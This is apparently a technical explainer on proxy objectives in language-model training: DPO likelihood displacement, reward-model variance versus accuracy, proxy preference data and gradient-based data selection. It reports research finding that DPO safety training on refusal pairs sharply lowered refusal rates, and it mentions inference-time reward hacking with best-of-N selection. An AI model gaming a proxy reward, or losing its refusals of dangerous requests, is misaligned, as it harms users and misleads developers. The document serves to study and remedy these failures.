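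Lu and Jiang observed this kind of interference when they trained three models on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With some ways of combining the rewards, including fixed weights, answers became shorter and clearer but accuracy quickly fell. Other ways kept accuracy high but did little for brevity and clarity. Accuracy sometimes rose early in training and fell later, which is consistent with the rule because the covariances change with the policy. The outcome also depended on the model, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three objectives under training procedures that caused interference in other models.

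## Do preference losses and learned reward models raise the true reward?

For many tasks, no automatic checker can score a response, but people can say which of two responses is better. A developer can fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the policy on its scores, or train the policy on the comparisons directly. Both methods can raise the true reward, but neither is certain to. Direct training can move probability to a third response that nobody compared. Training on a reward model can hardly change the policy, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

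### The DPO loss and its gradient

Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the true reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct method, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the usual objective of RLHF, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The reference is normally the model before preference training, and β is here the strength of the penalty, not a smoothness constant. The best policy for this objective is the reference policy tilted towards the reward by 1/β:

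π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in reward. Let y⁺ be the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss on a pair is then

ℓ = −ln σ(m), with m = β ln[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

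and its gradient is

∇ℓ = −β σ(−m) [∇ln π(y⁺) − ∇ln π(y⁻)]

The weight σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference. It approaches 1 as the policy moves the wrong way on the pair and 0 as the margin m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

Fully minimising the DPO loss gives the best policy for the penalised objective if the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover all responses, and the model can represent that policy. The resulting policy's expected reward is then at least as high as the reference policy's. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) calls the last condition the key assumption behind DPO's design. These conditions don't guarantee that a single training step raises the expected reward.

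### How the preferred answer can become less likely

Write a for the gradient of ln π(y⁺) and b for the gradient of ln π(y⁻). A DPO step moves the parameters along a − b, so to first order the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

ln π(y⁺): ‖a‖² − ⟨a, b⟩

ln π(y⁻): ⟨a, b⟩ − ‖b‖²

Suppose the squared lengths are 1 for a and 4 for b, and the inner product is 1.5. The changes are then −0.5 for the preferred answer and −2.5 for the rejected one. The margin grows by 2 and the loss falls, although both answers become less likely. The preferred answer loses probability whenever ⟨a, b⟩ is larger than ‖a‖², which requires b to be longer than a and point in a similar direction.

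If every response had its own logit, the preferred response's log-probability could not fall, because it would change in proportion to 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻), which is positive. It falls because the two responses share parameters.

The lost probability goes to other responses. Suppose there is only one other, and the three have probabilities of 0.5 (preferred), 0.1 (rejected) and 0.4 (other). The preferred and rejected responses each lose probability at a rate of 0.25, so the other gains it at a rate of 0.5. The expected reward therefore rises only if the other response is better than the average of the two that the judge compared. If the other response paraphrases the preferred one, both have a reward of 1, and the rejected response has a reward of 0, the expected reward rises at a rate of 0.25. If instead the judge compared two refusals of a dangerous request, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and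 the other response complies and has a reward of 0, the expected reward falls at a rate of 0.475.

The shift is obvious after a longer step. Suppose training changes only the vector from which the model computes its logits. A step that raises the log-probability margin by 2 then changes the three probabilities to 0.18, 0.005 and 0.82. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.598.

DPO can also lower the expected reward while making the preferred response more likely, because the better of two responses may still be poor. Consider an example in which each response has its own logit, and the preferred response, the rejected response and a third response have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.2, 0 and 1. The preferred response's probability rises at a rate of 0.24. Half of that increase comes from the third response, which has the highest reward, so the expected reward falls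 at a rate of 0.072. In this example, it would have been better for the preferred response's probability to fall.

### Experiments on likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answers' log-probability "likelihood displacement". To test whether it needs long answers or many examples, they used DPO in each run to train a model on a single prompt. The prompt asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

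| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

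The third case is harmless because a different spelling of "yes" means the same thing. In the others, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning, even though both answers in each pair meant roughly the same thing.

The explanation lies in how a language model computes a token's logit, which is the inner product of the token's vector with the model's hidden vector for the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two vectors share, which for "No" and "Never" is probably the negative meaning. The remaining direction can point towards unrelated tokens or tokens with the opposite meaning.

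For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden vectors. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Their score is

⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the condition for displacement above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients, and a developer can compute it without any training. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits separating the two answers as a warning sign, but it didn't predict the fall.

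In the most worrying result, safety training with DPO made models refuse dangerous requests less often. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most such requests and had each write two answers per request. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which both answers complied, also lowered the refusal rate.

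This training didn't target helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. However, DPO often improves general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in that setting. Displacement does the most damage when the two answers are alike and the alternatives are much worse.

### Remedies for displacement

One remedy is to add the preferred answer's log loss to the DPO loss. In the numerical example, adding it with the same weight changes the step direction from a − b to 2a − b. The preferred log-probability then rises by 0.5, the rejected one falls by 1, and the margin grows by 1.5. Halving the weight on the rejected answer instead gives a step in the same direction, so for a single pair the two changes differ only in step size.

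In the refusal experiment, the added loss prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data worked better. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose more than with the added loss. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. The drawback is that this filter discards at least 85 per cent of the comparisons. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models also avoided displacement, without any filter.

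*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO, both the preferred and the rejected answer also become much less likely on held-out test pairs. Memorising the training pairs therefore can't be the whole cause. A developer can check for this by tracking the preferred answers' log-probability on held-out pairs as well as the margin.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks in the right order. But by the covariance rule, a small tilt towards the score s raises the true reward r at the rate

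Cov(s, r) = ρ · sd(s) · sd(r)

where ρ is the correlation between them and sd is the standard deviation, all computed over the policy's current responses. Accuracy is related to ρ but doesn't determine it, and it carries no information about sd(s).

Suppose the policy gives three kinds of response, and two reward models score them.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
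| Wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but clumsy | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Right and clear | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong. But A gives the two common responses nearly the same score. Its scores have a variance of 0.010 and a covariance with the true reward of 0.008, compared with 0.249 and 0.200 for B. A small tilt towards B's scores therefore raises the true reward about 25 times as fast as the same tilt towards A's. The next table shows the expected true reward after larger tilts.

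| Tilt t | Towards A | Towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.587 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.801 |

Model A gives the better result after enough training, because model B scores the clumsy answer higher. The better choice therefore depends on how far the developer plans to train.

GRPO's normalisation would hide most of this difference, because 92 per cent of groups of eight would contain no clear answer, and the two models give identical normalised scores in those groups. The normalisation helps here only because A's difference of 0.01 is correct. With a real reward model, normalisation would amplify small random errors just as much.

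*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the result. Policy-gradient training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount, where V is the score's variance under the starting policy, averaged over training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model does well because it scores one good response far above the rest, so its errors in ranking the rest hardly matter. This second proof assumes that every response has its own logit, and both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps.

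In their experiments, they used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained other reward models on its preferences and rescaled all the scores to a common range. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between true rewards while preserving their order.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
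|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned models and sometimes fell.

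After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. As Razin and colleagues also point out, the negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because the comparison included only a few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow.

High variance in a reward model's score doesn't help if the variation doesn't track the true reward. In a second experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the policies trained with it did not end up with a higher true reward. The best reward model differed between policies, as the covariance rule predicts, because changing the policy changes all three factors.

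### Which pairs the accuracy refers to

A reward model's accuracy figure applies only to the pairs it was tested on. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) defines accuracy with respect to the distribution of those pairs. It also cites a result by Pukdee and colleagues (2026) that a reward model needs fewer comparisons when the two responses in each pair differ more in reward and when the comparisons connect the different responses well. But a model that learns mostly from such easy pairs may fail to distinguish between a trained policy's responses, which are harder to tell apart.

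A learned reward model can be inaccurate even when the labels are correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and that some of them are inaccurate outside those comparisons.

Accuracy matters more if the developer leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to pick the best of N sampled responses, because the choice then depends only on the order of the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some experiments with imperfect reward models, the true reward fell as N increased, starting from the smallest values of N. It fell more when the reward model had been trained on noisy labels or less data.

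### When proxy preferences help to learn the true ones

Often a developer has many comparisons from ordinary raters and a few from experts. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give sufficient conditions under which the cheap comparisons reduce the number of expert ones needed. Their example is a medical question-answering system that learns from student doctors and an experienced doctor. The proxy policy is the best KL-penalised policy for the students' preferences, and the true policy is the same for the experienced doctor's. In their conference poster, Zhu and colleagues list three conditions:

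1. If the proxy policy gives similar distributions of answers to two prompts, so does the true policy. Formally, the distance between the true policy's two distributions is at most L times the distance between the proxy policy's, for some fixed L.
2. Every distribution of answers that the true policy gives to some prompt is one that the proxy policy gives to some prompt, though not necessarily the same one.
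3. A small number D of coordinates is enough to describe all these distributions, and small changes in the coordinates correspond to small changes in the distribution.

The first condition implies that prompts with the same answers under the proxy policy also have the same answers under the true policy. In the 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues also required the converse.

Under these conditions, the true policy is the proxy policy with a small function, called an adapter, inserted in the middle. The developer therefore first trains the whole model on the proxy comparisons with DPO, then freezes it and trains only the adapter on the expert comparisons. The number of expert comparisons that suffices grows roughly as a constant to the power D. Without the proxy data, the exponent is the dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts, which could be far larger. If the constant were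 10 in both cases, reducing the exponent from 10 to 2 would reduce this factor from ten billion to 100.

These numbers are upper limits on the number of comparisons needed, so they don't prove that learning from experts alone requires that many. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has recovered the shared parts of the model exactly.

All three conditions can hold even when training on the proxy lowers the true reward. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient and two treatments. The experienced doctor's policy gives each kind its proper treatment 90 per cent of the time, and the students' policy does so only 10 per cent of the time. The conditions then hold with L = 1 and D = 1. A model that starts by choosing at random gives the proper treatment half the time, and full training on the students' preferences lowers this to 10 per cent. The true reward rises only in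 the second stage, when a few expert comparisons are enough to train the adapter to swap the treatments.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because expertise often consists of noticing differences that others miss. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an experienced doctor knows that a morning headache needs further checks, while a student attributes it to stress. If the student gives the same advice for an afternoon headache, the condition fails, because the proxy policy (the student) treats the two patients alike and the true policy (the doctor) doesn't. An adapter that receives only the distinctions the proxy policy makes can't separate the two patients.

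The conditions are more plausible when the cheap raters have the same training as the experts but weigh the same facts differently. They also hold in the poster's toy example, which flattens the true policy into a proxy by dividing every log-probability by 5 and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues don't expect the conditions to hold for anonymous crowd workers or potentially adversarial raters.

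A developer can't verify the conditions directly, because they concern the complete distributions of answers to every possible prompt. The first condition is easier to refute, since that takes only two prompts that the cheap raters treat alike and the experts treat differently. But searching for such a pair uses the scarce expert judgements the method is meant to save, and finding no counterexample in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists.

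## How can transfer be measured, and what can be changed when it is weak?

A developer can measure transfer at a checkpoint by estimating the gradients of L and D on separate sets of examples, comparing them, and scoring a trial step on held-out data. If transfer is weak, the developer can change the training examples, the trainable parameters or the step itself. Most of these changes require a good estimate of the gradient of D, which is usually the hardest part to get.

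### Measuring transfer at one checkpoint

The following procedure is based on the one that Shen used for a gridworld agent and a language model.

1. Set aside three groups of examples that don't overlap: candidates for training, a probe set for L and a probe set for D.
2. Switch off random components such as dropout, and compute the average gradient on each probe set. Keep only the entries for trainable parameters. The results are estimates of g_L and g_D.
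3. Compute the cosine, the calibration scale c, and the calibration gap κ divided by the length of g_D.
4. Choose a step size. For the language model, Shen took the largest step on a fixed list for which the first-order rule predicted the proxy gain to within 10 per cent on a further set of examples.
5. Update a copy of the model on one candidate and measure how much L and D change on the probe sets. Repeat from the same checkpoint for the other candidates.

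The probe sets for L and D need to be separate because anything unusual about a shared example would affect both gradients and distort their inner product. With independent sets, these errors cancel on average.

A developer who uses the measurements to pick a candidate needs fresh data to score it. If 32 candidates all had a true gain of zero and independent measurement errors, the best would still appear to gain about two standard errors. Shen therefore splits each of the language model's probe sets in half, picks a candidate using one half, scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores.

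The decision gradient is easy to compute when there are only a few possible answers, because the probability of the right one is a smooth function of the parameters. For free text, the developer has to sample responses and use the policy gradient described earlier. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that with on-policy responses and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's normalisation preserves the expected direction of this gradient for a single problem. But normalisation also reweights the problems, so the average over a set of them can point in a different direction from g_D.

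### Noise and cost

Noise usually makes the measured cosine too close to zero, because it lengthens the estimated gradients without changing their average inner product. In the two-parameter example with the widely separated targets, (−0.4, 5.8) and (4.4, −3.8), the true cosine is 0.89. If the developer knows g_D exactly but estimates g_L from one random example, the measured cosine is either −0.07 or 0.76, with an average of 0.34. With 100 random examples, it is typically about 0.87. The developer can correct for this by splitting a probe set in two and using the inner product of the two halves' gradients to estimate the true gradient's squared length.

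A different problem with trial steps is that their gains are tiny. In Shen's language-model experiment, training on the candidate with the largest proxy gain raised the average probability of a right answer by only 0.014 percentage points. If that probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions, an average over 512 questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, about a hundred times the gain. Shen therefore computes the change on each question and averages the changes, so that differences in difficulty between questions cancel.

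This works less well if the developer can only sample answers and mark them right or wrong. Near 50 per cent accuracy, detecting a gain of 0.1 percentage points at two standard errors takes about two million independent answers from each version of the model. The developer then has to either take larger steps or stop scoring single steps and rely on the estimated gradient.

Computing the gradients takes little computation when no sampling is needed. Shen's two probe sets contain 1,024 examples, so processing them once takes roughly as much computation as 64 training updates with a batch size of 16. Sampling responses adds much more. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consider the computation needed for fresh responses prohibitive, so in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* they estimate each example's influence from off-policy data. This saves computation but brings back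 the errors caused by stale data.

### A gridworld with exact returns

Shen's first experiment removes all sampling noise from D by using a task small enough for Shen to compute the expected return and its gradient exactly. An agent has at most 25 steps to move around a 5×5 grid with two goals. Its policy is a small neural network that Shen first trained with PPO for 8,000 steps. The proxy is the log loss for imitating a teacher, who may take the best route, take a worse route or go to the wrong goal.

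Raising the share of wrong-goal demonstrations in the proxy from zero to 100 per cent lowered the cosine from 0.96 to −0.69. Shen then used the formula from the proof of the collinearity theorem to construct a harmful direction, and took a step in that direction. In all 20 runs with different random seeds, the step lowered L, typically by 0.00094, and raised D, typically by 0.0014.

Over 50 updates, the difference between the decision gain and the rescaled proxy gain stayed below the cumulative bound in every run. At the end, the difference was only 1.9 per cent of the bound, so the bound was very loose. It was also not a strict guarantee, because Shen estimated the smoothness constants numerically.

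### A language model on multiple-choice mathematics

The second experiment used the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base and AQuA-RAT, a set of mathematics questions, each with five options and a written rationale. Shen trained the model briefly on about 400 examples, then measured transfer with LoRA adapters as the trainable parameters. The proxy is the mean log loss per token on the rationale and the answer letter. The decision risk is minus the model's probability for the correct letter, out of the five, given the question and the reference rationale.

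Shen created a known mismatch by replacing the right letter with a wrong one in up to 75 per cent of the proxy's probe examples. The table shows the median over five seeds, next to the gridworld results.

| Experiment and proxy data | Cosine | κ divided by length of g_D | Rank correlation of Λ and U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, no wrong-goal demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Gridworld, only wrong-goal demonstrations | −0.69 | 1.00 | −0.57 |
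| Language model, original labels | 0.074 | 0.997 | 0.15 |
| Language model, 75% wrong labels | −0.605 | 1.00 | −0.17 |

A cosine of 0.074 means the two gradients are almost at right angles, even though every label is correct. The way log loss weights tokens probably explains much of this. The answer letter is a single token after a long rationale, and given the reference rationale, the model may already assign the right letter a high probability. That token then contributes little to the gradient. A wrong letter has a low probability, so it contributes much more, which would explain why changing one token per example was enough to reverse the cosine's sign. Shen did not give the answer letter extra weight, so it is unknown whether that would raise the cosine.

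The proxy step is still useful despite the low cosine. The calibration scale was 0.249, so a small step on the population loss would produce about a quarter of a unit of decision gain per unit of proxy gain. The scale is this high because the decision gradient was about 3.4 times as long as the proxy gradient. Because the cosine is low, however, a step of the same length in a better direction would produce much more decision gain.

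With 75 per cent wrong labels, a step along the constructed harmful direction lowered L by 0.00134 and raised D by 0.00465 on held-out examples, with the same signs in all five seeds. This is a fairly easy case because the gradients already pointed in largely opposite directions, so even a small step on the population proxy would have raised D. Shen does not report the same held-out test for the original labels. The constructed direction also combines two population gradients, and it may be that no actual training example produces it.

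In the step-size test from the discussion of curvature, the slope for the proxy gain was 2.01 (95 per cent interval 1.90 to 2.15), consistent with the predicted value of 2. The slope for the decision gain was 1.34, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.68 that excludes 2, and Shen could fit this slope in only four of the five seeds.

First-order predictions became unreliable over longer runs. Shen recomputed both gradients at every step and summed the signed first-order terms to predict the difference between the decision gain and c times the proxy gain. The error was 0.27 times the size of the predicted difference after one step, 0.35 times after five and 1.19 times after 50. This ratio was erratic in between, with an interval of 0.3 to 33 after ten steps, because the first-order terms nearly cancelled in some runs. Since the gradients were recomputed at every step, the error must come mainly from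 curvature within the steps. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would roughly halve the error.

These language-model results come from one preprint and one small model. The model always saw the reference rationale, so the experiment measured how well the model reads an answer off the rationale rather than how well it solves problems. Without certified smoothness constants, the measurements can't prove that any particular step is safe. The intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of probe examples, so the uncertainty in the cosine is larger than its interval of 0.069 to 0.087.

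### Choosing examples by their proxy gain

A developer with a pool of candidates might train on the one with the largest proxy gain. The regret of this choice is the decision gain of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Shen proves that

regret ≤ 2ηκG + η²(β_D + cβ_L)G²

where G is at least as large as the length of every candidate's gradient. The proof uses the one-step bound, by which every candidate's U is within some distance δ of cΛ. The choice can therefore overrate the chosen candidate by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ, which gives a regret of at most 2δ.

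In the two-parameter example, the candidates with the widely separated targets have exactly the same proxy gain, but their decision gains to first order are −0.8η and 8.8η. Choosing the wrong one reduces the decision gain by 9.6η. The bound on this reduction is 10.4η plus the curvature term, so it is nearly tight here.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because κ counts misalignment that affects all candidates equally. Suppose instead that the two candidates have gradients (−1, −1) and (−3, −1). Both move y by the same amount, so the mismatch between L and D in y can't affect how they rank. The proxy gains are 3η and 7η and the decision gains are 2η and 6η, so the proxy ranks the candidates correctly, but the first-order part of the bound still allows a regret of 5.7η.

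Shen's refined bound therefore replaces 2κG with the largest value of

|⟨g_D − c g_L, g_τ − g_σ⟩|

over all pairs of candidates τ and σ, and allows any c ≥ 0. In the last example, c = 1 makes this zero. For the widely separated targets it gives exactly 9.6. In the language-model experiment, the refined first-order bound was only about 3 per cent of the original one, which shows that most of the misalignment did not affect comparisons between candidates.

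Even so, the remaining misalignment made the ranking poor. Shen also tested whether the candidate with the largest proxy gain led by enough to prove that it had the largest decision gain. In the gridworld, the test succeeded in 19 of 20 seeds when there were no wrong-goal demonstrations, and in none when a quarter of the demonstrations were wrong. It never succeeded for the language model. The next table shows the median decision gain from one step on the candidate that each rule picked from a pool of 32. Gains are in units of 0.01 percentage points of probability on the right answer.

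| Rule for choosing the example | Decision gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.9 | −1.5 to 2.4 |
| Highest cosine with g_L | 0.8 | −0.8 to 11.6 |
| Largest proxy gain | 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Largest measured decision gain | 9.4 | 6.0 to 11.3 |

Choosing candidates by proxy gain achieved about a seventh of the gain from choosing them by direct measurement of D. Shen picked and scored the candidates on different halves of the probe set, so the advantage of direct measurement is not just luck. The first three rules have overlapping intervals, so their order is uncertain. The rank correlation of 0.15 between Λ and U is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.51.

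Measuring D directly requires a trial update and an evaluation for every candidate. That is feasible for 32 candidates but not for hundreds of thousands.

### Choosing examples by gradient similarity

For large datasets, developers can use the first-order rule and skip the trial updates. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) select instruction-tuning examples for a target task from about 270,000 candidates. They first train a model on a random 5 per cent of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, they compute the update Adam would make on each candidate and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. A candidate's score is the cosine between this update and the loss gradient on a few examples of the target task, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints. They then train on the 5 per cent with the highest scores.

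They use the cosine because the inner product favours short responses. The loss averages over tokens, so a short response tends to have a larger gradient norm.

In nine comparisons, covering three models and three benchmarks, the selected data beat a random 5 per cent by 0.6 to 3.7 points. They beat the full dataset in five of the nine. Computing the gradient features took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes, but the developer can reuse them for other target tasks. When Xia and colleagues instead took the gradients from the original model, before the initial training, performance averaged 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the usual method. This comparison also left out Adam's rescaling, but it suggests that gradients at the starting checkpoint can be a poor guide to training that moves far from it.

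LESS estimates how much each candidate training example lowers the log loss on the target task. It therefore addresses the mismatch between the training data and the target data, but not the one between log loss and the task reward. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that lowering validation loss doesn't always raise accuracy.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found this second mismatch in practice in an independent study, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted candidates into ten groups by their distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. They did this for each of three distance measures. Closer examples reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples only when they measured distance with LESS's gradients. Yet when they compared the closest groups, the examples picked by an ordinary text-embedding model led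 to better performance on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

In Nayak and colleagues' wider comparison, gradient-based selection did best on three of the five tasks, but random selection was often competitive, especially with larger training sets. With a different pool of candidates, the distance measures, which need less compute, matched or beat gradients on task performance. LESS's rule of taking the highest scores overall also often did worse than taking the best match for each target example in turn. One possible reason is that the first-order score rates a duplicate as highly as the original, although the second copy usually adds less.

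*NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the mismatch between validation loss and task reward. Its method, NICE, selects training data using a policy gradient of the actual metric, such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests, instead of the gradient of the validation loss. It needs reference answers only if the metric does. In the paper's experiments, NICE outperformed selection methods based on log loss. *GradAlign* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, ranking candidate problems by the cosine between their policy gradient and that of a validation set.

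In the two-parameter example, the two candidates with widely separated targets have gradients of equal length and equal inner products with g_L, so a LESS-style score computed from g_L is the same for both. A NICE-style score computed from g_D is higher for the second candidate, which lowers the decision risk.

The disadvantage of NICE is noise. On tasks that the model rarely solves, most small groups of samples contain no right answer, so, as with GRPO, they give no information about how to improve. LESS still gets a usable gradient from a demonstration on these tasks. NICE is therefore more promising when the model already succeeds some of the time, and LESS when it almost never does.

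*ROSE* (2025) selects training examples by their influence on a preference loss over a few validation pairs. Training on the selected 5 per cent of the data gave results competitive with training on the full dataset. This method avoids sampling responses, but a preference loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely (see the section on preference losses).

### Choosing which parameters to train

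Freezing parameters can remove a conflict between L and D. In the two-parameter example, gradient descent on L from (0, 0) ends at (2, 0), where D = 0, if the developer trains only x. It ends at (2, 1), where D = 3, if the developer trains both parameters. The initial calibration gap is 0 in the first case and 0.894 in the second.

Shen proves that enlarging the update space never shrinks the gap. For any c, the remainder g_D − c g_L in the smaller space is the projection of the remainder in the larger space, and a projection can't be longer than the original vector. But the larger space can contain better models, so its lowest possible decision risk is at least as low as the smaller space's.

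A small gap is not enough reason to choose a space. If the developer trains only y, the initial gap is also 0 because D is flat in y at the start, but training ends at (0, 1) with D = 5, which is worse than the starting value of 2.

The gap can also grow when alignment improves. Suppose g_L = (1, 10) and g_D = (−1, 10). With only the first parameter trainable, the gradients point in opposite directions and the gap is 1. With both trainable, the gap rises to 1.99, but the cosine rises from −1 to 0.98 because both gradients have the same large second component. Dividing the gap by the length of g_D shows the improvement, since the ratio falls from 1 to 0.20.

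In Shen's experiments, training in the largest space gave the lowest decision risk. For the gridworld agent, the gap rose from 0.009 with four trainable parameters to 0.49 with all of them, yet training all of them on the proxy gave the lowest final decision risk in all 20 seeds. For the language model, Shen trained adapters in the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 24 blocks. The gap rose from 0.30 with one block to 2.12 with 24, yet training all 24 gave the lowest decision risk in all five seeds.

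These results don't show that more parameters are always better. The language-model runs lasted only 20 updates, so harm that builds up slowly might not have appeared. All the spaces also used the same step size and number of updates. Gradients are longer in a larger space, so the model with more trainable parameters probably moved further, and part of its advantage may come from more training. A developer can avoid this by comparing the spaces at equal proxy gain, or by choosing the step size for each that gives the lowest held-out decision risk.

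### Skipping harmful proxy steps

A developer who can estimate g_D during training can use the proxy gradient only when it agrees with g_D. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) studies a main loss and an auxiliary loss, which correspond to D and L here. Its main rule adds the two gradients if their cosine similarity is zero or positive and otherwise follows only the main gradient. A second version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine similarity, or by zero if the similarity is negative, before adding it to the main gradient.

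In both versions, the inner product of the combined direction with g_D is at least ‖g_D‖². To first order, the step therefore lowers D at least as fast as a step on D alone. Du and colleagues prove that training converges to a critical point of the main loss if the steps are small enough. They don't prove that the auxiliary loss speeds up training, and in one of their toy examples the auxiliary loss slows training down.

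In the two-parameter example, always adding the two gradients leads to x = 2 and y = 1/7, where D is 0.06. With the skipping rule and small steps, D tends to 0. Near x = 2, the gradients conflict whenever y is clearly between 0 and 1, so the proxy can no longer pull y away from its best value.

The guarantee depends on including g_D in every step. If the developer follows only the proxy and stops when the cosine turns negative, each small enough step still helps, but training can end early. In the example with a step size of 0.1, training ends after five updates, with D = 1.20.

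Du and colleagues tested the skipping rule on pairs of image-classification tasks. When the second task was to recognise a very different object, ordinary joint training did worse on the main task than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually recovered the lost performance, but it didn't start blocking the second task until around step 15,000. They suggest that noisy estimates of the cosine may be partly responsible for the delay. They prefer the version of the rule that uses only the cosine's sign, because the sign is easier to estimate than the exact value. Even so, if the true inner product equals one standard error of a normally distributed estimate, the measured sign is wrong 16 per cent of the time.

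### Projecting out the conflict

Instead of discarding the whole proxy gradient, a developer can remove only the part that affects D to first order. Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, use the direction

d = g_D + λ(g_L − [⟨g_L, g_D⟩/‖g_D‖²] g_D)

where λ sets the weight of the proxy. The expression in round brackets is at right angles to g_D, so ⟨d, g_D⟩ = ‖g_D‖². A small step along −d lowers D as fast as a step on D alone, to first order, and uses the remaining freedom to lower L. The projection also removes the part of g_L that would help D. A developer who wants to keep that help can project only when the inner product is negative.

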